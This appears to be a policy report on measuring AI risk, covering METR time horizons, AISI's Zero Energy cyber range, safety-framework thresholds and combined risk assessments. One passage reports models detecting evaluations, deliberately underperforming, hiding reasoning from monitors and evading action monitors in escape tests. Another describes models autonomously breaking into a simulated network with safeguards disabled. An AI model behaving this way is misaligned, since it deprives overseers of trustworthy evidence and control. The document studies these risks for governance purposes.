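P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and b is 1. It would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, but 98% only of tasks that take 33 minutes. A hospital would care about the 98% figure. Low success rates can matter more for misuse, since an attacker who can try 20 times may need to succeed only once.

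Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025 when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

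A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take people about 27 hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The success rate also varies between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average of 50% can therefore include a dangerous task that the model completes every time.

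Time horizons for individual models are also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The trend across models is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

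However, each doubling of AI time horizons may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

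Results on checkable software tasks carry over poorly to other work. In its January note, METR put time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models in its November tests to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

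The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff may give AI messier tasks than METR does, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a government that wants to know what AI can do in an ordinary office should ask for the companies' internal data.

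If the trend in METR's figures holds, an eight-month-old assessment covers models with about a fifth of the current time horizon.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

A time horizon covers many kinds of software work, most of them harmless. To learn about a particular danger, testers build a task that resembles it. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish without human help.

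In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

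| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs are enough to show that success wasn't luck, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of solving the network 12 times in a row.

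Those runs all took place on a single network, under conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what the model without safeguards could do to a well-configured network that nobody is defending, rather than how often an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a bank.

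Models' results are easier to compare on a test that they can't yet complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, groups challenges on real software and hardware by difficulty. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. Irregular's test therefore has room to show further improvement, unlike AISI's range, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did.

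### Company thresholds and alert levels

A test score serves as a warning only if someone has decided beforehand which scores are alarming. The leading AI companies do this in documents they usually call safety frameworks. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets the level at which the company must have stronger safeguards.

A company needs time to build those safeguards, so it should also run early-warning evaluations, which are tests that a model would pass some time before it became dangerous. The company starts preparing when a model reaches a set score, called the alert level. The faster models improve, the further below the danger level this score should be.

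Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours, that the company tests every three months, and that new safeguards take two months. A model could pass the alert level the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one, so the company needs five months' warning. If horizons double every seven months, the alert level should be 100 × 2^(−5/7), or 61 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it should be 38 hours. If the measured horizon could be half the true one, the company should halve that to 19 hours. A company that set its alert level in 2025 and hasn't changed it since may have lost much of its margin.

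*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how thresholds should work in pairs. A risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, and each level of risk requires a matching level of control. OpenAI's cyber results are a rough example. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at its launch, and AISI's test supports that rating. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to defeat its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can see that control improved, but they still need to know what refusal rate would be high enough for a model rated "Critical".

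Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI found this sort of gap throughout the industry. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

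Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A government can't use a threshold as an indicator if it can't tell when a model has crossed it. Most companies also had almost no process for finding dangers outside their chosen categories. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The study scored written commitments, and a company may act more or less carefully than its documents require.

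### Measuring how far AI automates AI research

AI that speeds up AI research would leave less time to respond to every other danger. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure it.

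| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments that AI designs, runs and interprets | How much work people have handed over | Many trivial experiments can inflate it |
| Time that researchers spend prompting, waiting for and checking AI | How much faster a person finishes a task | It requires detailed logs or screen recordings |
| Researchers' own estimates of AI's help | Benefits that logs would miss | People can misjudge their own speed |
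| Rate of improvement in the company's models | Whether research as a whole has sped up | More chips or more staff could be the cause |

The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up a project, because the tasks people still do limit the overall pace. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project finishes only twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09, or 19%, of the original time and finishes about five times as fast. A government should therefore ask companies which tasks people still do.

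The most detailed estimate so far relies mainly on the rate of improvement. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a multiplicative scale gives a 1.7-fold speed-up (2^0.8) from AI alone.

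If AI progress doubles in speed, as much of it happens during a one-year delay in regulation as happened during a two-year delay before. But the estimate covers one company over about a year, and the lower end of its range would mean a fairly modest change. Only the companies can supply better data, but Sarma and colleagues point out that none wants to publish such figures alone, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, possibly with a government's help.

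### The record of forecasts

Forecasts are the only indicator that directly addresses events that haven't begun. Their accuracy has depended heavily on the forecaster and the subject.

The results of large expert surveys on AI have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecast moved between those surveys. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed were predicting harms by 2030, so nobody can yet check the accuracy of most of their answers.

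AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots competed with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. A government could now ask an AI system for hundreds of short-range forecasts every day at little cost. But the contest questions resolve within months, and a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe.

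A scenario is a detailed story about one possible future, which planners can compare with events. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom wrote the scenario, calculate from METR's estimate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the same scenario gives task horizons more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Both comparisons can be correct, because research may speed up even if AI still fails at most long, messy tasks. Since a scenario can be too slow on one measure and too fast on another, it is useful for choosing what to monitor but unreliable for predicting when events will happen.

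Forecasts about capability tests can also become hard to score if the test changes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a top time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original number, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and the old set might have given a longer horizon. Anyone who commissions a forecast should specify the test that will settle it and keep running that test until the deadline.

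Predictions of rare disasters are hard to test. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is 90% by the first estimate and 99% by the second, so a quiet decade would hardly show who was right. Forecasts of the steps that would come before a disaster are more useful, such as when a downloadable model will first solve Zero Energy. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because a minister can do little with a 20% forecast unless the forecasters also estimate how a particular policy would change it.

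### How the indicators fail

Tests become less informative as models improve. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its updated set had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and by May it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. When Cotra revised her forecast, the confidence interval for the newest model ran from about 5 hours to 66. At AISI, five months of work produced a test that two models solved on their first try. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A test that a model always passes gives only a minimum for its ability, so testers need to start building the next test well before models solve the current one.

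Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting that it was under evaluation. A test result that shows a dangerous ability is more trustworthy than one that shows none, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

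Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another program, can read it for signs of deception. Reading this reasoning used to be a partial way to detect dangers early. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When models were told to escape from weak simulated enclosures in tests, a monitor that saw only their actions missed recent models more often than earlier ones. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

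Alerts can fall while a danger grows if the monitor catches a smaller share of cases, just as a change in reporting can distort incident counts. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a model's improper actions and flags 40 in a month, which means the model took 50. A later model evades the monitor more often, so the monitor catches only 40%. If it now flags 30 in a month, improper actions have risen to 75. Companies can estimate the share a monitor catches by planting known cases and counting how many it finds. A government that receives alert counts should also ask for that share.

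Outside evaluators may also be missing the most capable models. METR publishes horizons only for public models and warns that its list may not include all of the most capable ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If an internal model were six months ahead and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, its horizon would be about 86 hours when the best public model had reached 27. Keeping such a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own staff and AI agents still use it.

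### Evaluators inside the companies

The main response in late 2026 was to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. The six evaluators also received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for narrower projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements, using the companies' announcements and, for OpenAI, the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

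| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Company's power to redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
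| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

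Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. An evaluator with broad access may find a danger that nobody had thought to ask about, which a project with a fixed question could miss. The evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help the company's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

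METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

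Publishing everything would be a poor solution if the evidence would help competitors or attackers. But Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it applies to rival companies, not to a government office that can keep it secret. Such an office could have its own experts read the full report and check whether they reach the same conclusions as METR. It would need a legal right to the report, because all these arrangements are voluntary.

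### From capability to risk

Even a perfect test of capability would leave out most of what determines risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 people have a capable AI model without working safeguards, 1% of them want to use it to break into companies' systems, each attacker tries 50 targets, and 10% of the attempts succeed. That makes 2,000 × 0.01 × 50 × 0.1, or 100 break-ins. If a better model doubles the success rate, there are 200. If someone instead releases a model of the original strength for anyone to download, and 200,000 people obtain it, there are 10,000, a hundredfold increase without any improvement in what AI can do.

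Access to models is therefore worth tracking as closely as their capability. AISI found that in 2025 downloadable models trailed the frontier in its cyber tests by 6 to 10 months, and that the gap had since narrowed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the lag were the same as in 2025, a downloadable model could match it between May and September 2027. These dates are a reason to prepare but not a forecast, because AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps.

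Tests of an AI model don't measure whether people intend to misuse it. Police and intelligence services may know which groups are looking for AI tools, and the company running a model can see which accounts keep asking for help with attacks. Many criminals want to make money by hacking companies, but very few people want to start a pandemic, so equal scores on a hacking test and a biology test wouldn't imply equal risk.

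The harm an attacker can do depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's skill. AISI's ranges leave out the staff and software that monitor a real network, where an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access within minutes. However, many real companies are less well secured than Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A government could find out how urgent that is by running the same model, with permission, against copies of real hospital and water company networks.

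How people use a model can change the risk in either direction. The ability that let GPT-6.2 Astra get into Zero Energy for a median of $168 could also help a company find its own weaknesses for about the same price. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who uses it first and how quickly companies repair what they find. AI companies hold the records of use and network operators know how long repairs take, but a testing institute has this information only if someone sends it.

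## Combining both kinds of evidence in one assessment

Records of present harm and warnings of future danger come from different offices and in different units, but a government has one budget for both. Ranking the risks by how many people each is estimated to kill or injure works only when experts don't disagree widely about any of the estimates.

Suppose one AI risk is certain to cause 1,000 deaths a year. Another has killed nobody, but experts put the yearly chance that it kills a million people at anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, so its expected toll is between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year. The second risk ranks below the first on the most optimistic estimate and far above it on the most pessimistic, and the two are equal at a chance of 0.1%.

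Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can then depend on which average is used, and the minister never hears about that choice. The arithmetic mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.505%, which gives 5,050 expected deaths. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by powers of ten, is 0.1%, which gives 1,000 deaths and a tie.

A ranking is also a poor guide to spending. Suppose the same budget could cut the certain toll by 20% or the chance of the disaster by 5%. If the true chance is 0.2%, the disaster is the larger risk, with 2,000 expected deaths a year. But the money would save 200 lives a year if spent on reducing the certain toll, and only an expected 100 if spent on preventing the disaster.

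### Four separate scores

A better method is to score each risk on four factors without combining the scores. The table does this for the two hypothetical risks, with some details added.

| Score | Question | Certain risk | Possible disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present burden | How much harm does it do now? | 1,000 deaths a year | None recorded |
| Plausible worst case | How bad could it become, by a route that someone can describe? | 3,000 deaths a year | A million deaths |
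| Strength of evidence | How well supported are the other scores? | Strong: death certificates | Weak: expert estimates that differ a hundredfold |
| Preparedness | How much could people prevent, contain or repair? | A proven remedy with half the money it needs | No tested response |

If one risk has a heavier burden, a worse worst case and weaker preparedness than another, it deserves more attention whatever the weights. Here the scores conflict, so somebody has to decide how much a present death counts against a possible disaster. The table leaves that decision open instead of hiding it in a formula.

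An assessment should rate the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the risk. Weak evidence of a terrible outcome is a reason to fund research, and perhaps low-cost precautions. If officials lowered a risk's score because the evidence was weak, they would neglect the risks they know least about.

Adding the scores would bring back the single ranking. On a scale of 1 to 5, sexual deepfakes might get 4 for present burden and 2 for worst case, and AI help in making a pathogen might get 1 and 5. Both total 6, but deepfakes require fast removal of images and help for victims, while the pathogen risk requires safeguards before a model's release.

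The main objection to separate scores is that they let officials avoid a decision, or pick whichever score supports what they already wanted. Officials can limit this by defining the levels of each score before they fill in the table. They can also use the scores to choose a type of response. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, does this with urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility.

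| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| Urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Tests before release, with ways to intervene afterwards |

This is useful because governments no longer have to rank fraud against a possible engineered pandemic, and can give each the type of response it needs. However, the World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension, so two offices could put the same risk in different boxes. The boxes also don't show how much money each type of response should receive.

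### Cyberattack in three columns

Cyberattacks are a good test of the method because they already cause harm and could cause much more. Evidence about them comes from incidents, tests of what models can do, and the state of defences.

The incidents show that attackers use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies have found criminals and state-associated groups using AI in cyber operations. The FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and gain access to accounts. Nobody has a reliable count of such attacks. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards of all kinds in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. But the World Internet Conference, which compiled these totals, cautions that more records don't necessarily mean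 more incidents.

Tests give a clearer trend. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) cited a study in which the best models' success rate at reproducing real software flaws had risen from below 10% to almost 30% within the year. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, though nobody was defending it.

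Evidence about defences is the weakest of the three. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that about 40% had relatively stable arrangements for responding to and recovering from AI incidents. Fewer than 30% had them for sharing information and holding exercises across borders. But the researchers counted only rules and channels that explicitly mention AI. A country could therefore score badly despite having an excellent general cybersecurity agency, or score well because it has a new AI emergency plan, even if its hospital computers remain unrepaired.

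| Column | Reading in December 2026 | Strength of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Attackers use AI, at an unknown rate | Strong that it happens, weak on how often | Whether AI was involved in a typical break-in |
| Test results | The best models can take over a well-configured network that nobody is defending | Strong | How the models perform against active defenders |
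| State of defences | Uneven between countries | Weak for any particular network | Repair times and tested backups |

The test results are more alarming than anything the incident records can establish. This may be because most attackers don't yet use the best models, or because they use them without their victims realising. Defenders still have some time in the first case but are already late in the second. Faster repairs would help in both, so a government can pay for them now. It could also ask investigators to examine 50 randomly chosen break-ins for signs of AI use, to learn which explanation is closer to the truth.

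Each column also needs its own date. In November, the World Internet Conference cited OpenAI's July documentation in writing that frontier models couldn't yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target. AISI's result came out a few weeks later. Anyone writing the entry in December would describe the danger in stronger terms, although the result doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because Zero Energy had no active defenders.

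### Five attempts at a joint assessment

Several bodies already try to combine evidence about AI's risks. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's reports are international scientific assessments. The World Internet Conference's November publication includes an index of how ready governments are. The UK government keeps separate registers of acute and chronic risks, and the Dutch data protection authority publishes recurring reports on the risks of AI and algorithms.

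| Assessment | Method | Frequency | Treatment of disagreement | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Writers summarise research, with more than 100 experts contributing or advising | Yearly, with two interim updates in 2025 | Writers adopt reviewers' comments where they think it appropriate | Informing governments, without recommending policies |
| UN panel | 40 scientists and other experts assess research | Yearly, with briefs on particular topics | Broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point | Informing the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
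| Readiness index | Researchers check public documents from 24 countries | Planned as yearly, first published in November 2026 | Fixed rules decide each rating | Finding gaps in governance |
| UK registers | Officials score acute scenarios and describe chronic risks | Periodic, with editions of both in 2025 | One published score for each acute scenario | Emergency and long-term planning |
| Dutch reports | The regulator monitors AI and studies selected topics | About twice a year | The regulator gives its own view | Supervision and public warnings |

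The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in 2023. When its first edition came out in January 2025, models that reason step by step were new and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October, according to Bengio and colleagues, millions of people used such models every day. The writers therefore published a first interim update on 15 October. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced a second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November.

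The next full edition appeared in February 2026. When Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page on the updates in June, the page still listed only two. The February edition came before both the first completion of an AISI cyber range, in April, and the break-in at Hugging Face, in July. A government that relied on that edition alone in December would miss two of the year's most important pieces of evidence about cyber risk.

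The February edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They did so partly to complement the UN panel. This avoids duplication, but a government that wants present and future risks in one place can't rely on the report alone.

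The UN panel has the broader remit. The United Nations describes it as an early-warning system, although it can't set or enforce rules. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. They released their preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, from AI science and security to human rights and child safety. The next Dialogue session is planned for New York in 2027.

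Agreement between the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's assessment is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people work on both. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. If both assessments reach the same conclusion, officials should check whether they rely on the same studies before treating it as two separate findings.

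The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Members must disclose their own interests, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Ties to donors don't prove that any finding is wrong, but a government should look for a second source before it bases an expensive decision on a panel finding, particularly one that would help or hurt one of those companies.

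The readiness index assesses governments using a method that is unusually easy to check. The researchers answered 130 detailed yes-or-no questions about each country and combined the answers into 22 indicators. Each indicator has five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest). For safety research, a country can reach tier C if its institutions have published AI safety research since 2024. To reach tier S, it needs a national research institution or programme, dedicated funding, an official method for assessing risk and a recent national report. The index gives no country an overall score or rank.

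About 16 of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements (tier S or A) for spotting and monitoring AI risks. Only about six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which help countries learn from each other's or their companies' failures.

These figures show what governments have published, which isn't always what they can do. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed unpublished arrangements. China was one of the countries assessed, and most of the writing group worked at Chinese institutions. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were also among the contributors. The rules for each tier are public, so anyone who doubts a rating can redo it.

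National registers are closer to what a government needs because they feed into planning. The UK's *National Risk Register*, last revised in 2025, covers acute risks such as a flood or a cyberattack on hospitals. Officials choose a bad but realistic scenario for each risk and score its likelihood and impact. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers pressures, including AI, that build up over years.

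Listing chronic and acute risks separately makes sense, since nobody can assign a yearly probability to something that is already happening. But AI belongs on both lists. If better models make attacks on hospitals twice as likely, the chronic entry describes the cause and the acute entry describes the result. Unless the officials responsible for the two entries talk to each other, the acute likelihood will stay at its old value. The simplest fix is for each chronic entry to list the acute scores it could change.

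The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published its reports since 2023. In an edition from early 2025, it found that chatbot apps sold for friendship and mental health could give unreliable and sometimes harmful answers. Because it publishes twice a year, it can examine such products while people still use them. As a data protection authority, however, it is better placed to study discrimination, privacy and manipulation than cyber weapons or loss of control.

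### Split mandates

The UN panel may study AI only outside the military domain, and the World Internet Conference chose the same limit for its report. This limit is hard to apply when nobody knows who caused an incident. If criminals used an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack would fall within the panel's remit, but it probably wouldn't if a foreign army did the same. The hospital might take months to learn who was responsible, and its patients would need the same help in either case.

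The two international assessments have tried to manage their overlapping remits by dividing the work, but neither covers military risks. A national government can do better because it has its own defence ministry. It can define each entry by its effect, such as "hospital computers fail", and include every possible attacker. The defence ministry might refuse to share its evidence, but it could still supply a score, the date it was set and the name of an official who will answer questions.

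Similar gaps exist inside governments. If the data protection authority oversees hiring software, the health ministry oversees chatbots and the security services handle cyber weapons, nobody may be responsible for an AI supplier that all three depend on. The office that combines the evidence needs the right to ask each body for a score and to report publicly when one doesn't answer.

### Different standards of proof

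Experts in different fields mean different things by good evidence. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs, or 94%, in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The numbers come from administrative records and are probably close to exact. But as the World Internet Conference notes, the study can't separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire.

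Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives a probability of 95% to 100% that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. That range is the analysts' confidence in a forecast, whereas a statistician's 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty in a measurement. An official who entered both in a column headed "confidence" would wrongly treat them as comparable.

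The remedy is to give the evidence two scores, one for how sure we are that the harm happens or could happen, and one for how sure we are that AI causes it. The Korean job losses would score high on the first and low on the second. AISI's network test would score high on both, but only for what a model can do in a test. A high first score might be enough to justify paying for better employment records, while a tax on firms that use AI would need a high second score.

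### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

AI companies and security agencies hold much of the best evidence, and some of it will never become public. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that it could assess the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. The White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not release it, *AISN #79* reported in August (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Another government may therefore know that Washington has tested a model without knowing which tests it used or what would count as a bad result.

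The cryptography findings of late 2026 are a harder case because the evidence itself could be dangerous. On 2 December, the US government warned that findings by AI companies affect the security of some cryptography now in use. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had discovered weaknesses in methods that help secure the internet (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In their joint statement of 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings.

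Restricting access is reasonable, since a published method could help anyone who wants to read private messages or forge a bank's digital signature. But an official elsewhere now has to score the risk without seeing the evidence. The four scores might look like this:

| Score | Entry for the cryptography findings |
|---|---|
| Present burden | No publicly known attack |
| Plausible worst case | Attackers read or forge messages that banks, hospitals and governments rely on |
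| Strength of evidence | Two companies and the US government report weaknesses, but outsiders can't check the details |
| Preparedness | The share of important systems that have moved to newer cryptography |

The preparedness score doesn't depend on the secret. The US National Security Agency has advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Any government can count how many of its tax, health and payment systems still use older methods. It can start by upgrading those that hold records that must stay private for decades, because an attacker could copy encrypted records today and read them once a way to break the encryption becomes available.

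For the evidence score, a government could ask a few cleared experts to read the restricted findings and publish only a grade, its date and whether anyone independent has reproduced the result. This works best between allies, and a country without such allies would have to rely on public statements. The findings may also not stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A restricted finding should therefore have an early review date.

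Company evidence, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, needs a similar arrangement. If a company refuses, officials should record the refusal next to the evidence score, because a blank would make an untested risk look harmless.

### Scarce staff and countries outside the discussion

The UN panel says that few countries have the technical experts needed to assess the most capable models, and that even many rich countries do not. The readiness index is consistent with this, since only about five of its 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do once deployed. A team that needs two months to test a model can test six a year, and leading developers release more than that.

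Several countries have begun to share this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have tested AI agents together. Joint tests save effort, but they can't show how a model behaves in a language that no member tested. A country with few experts should therefore rely on shared results for capabilities that don't vary much from place to place, such as finding software flaws. Its own experts can test what does vary, such as whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in a local language.

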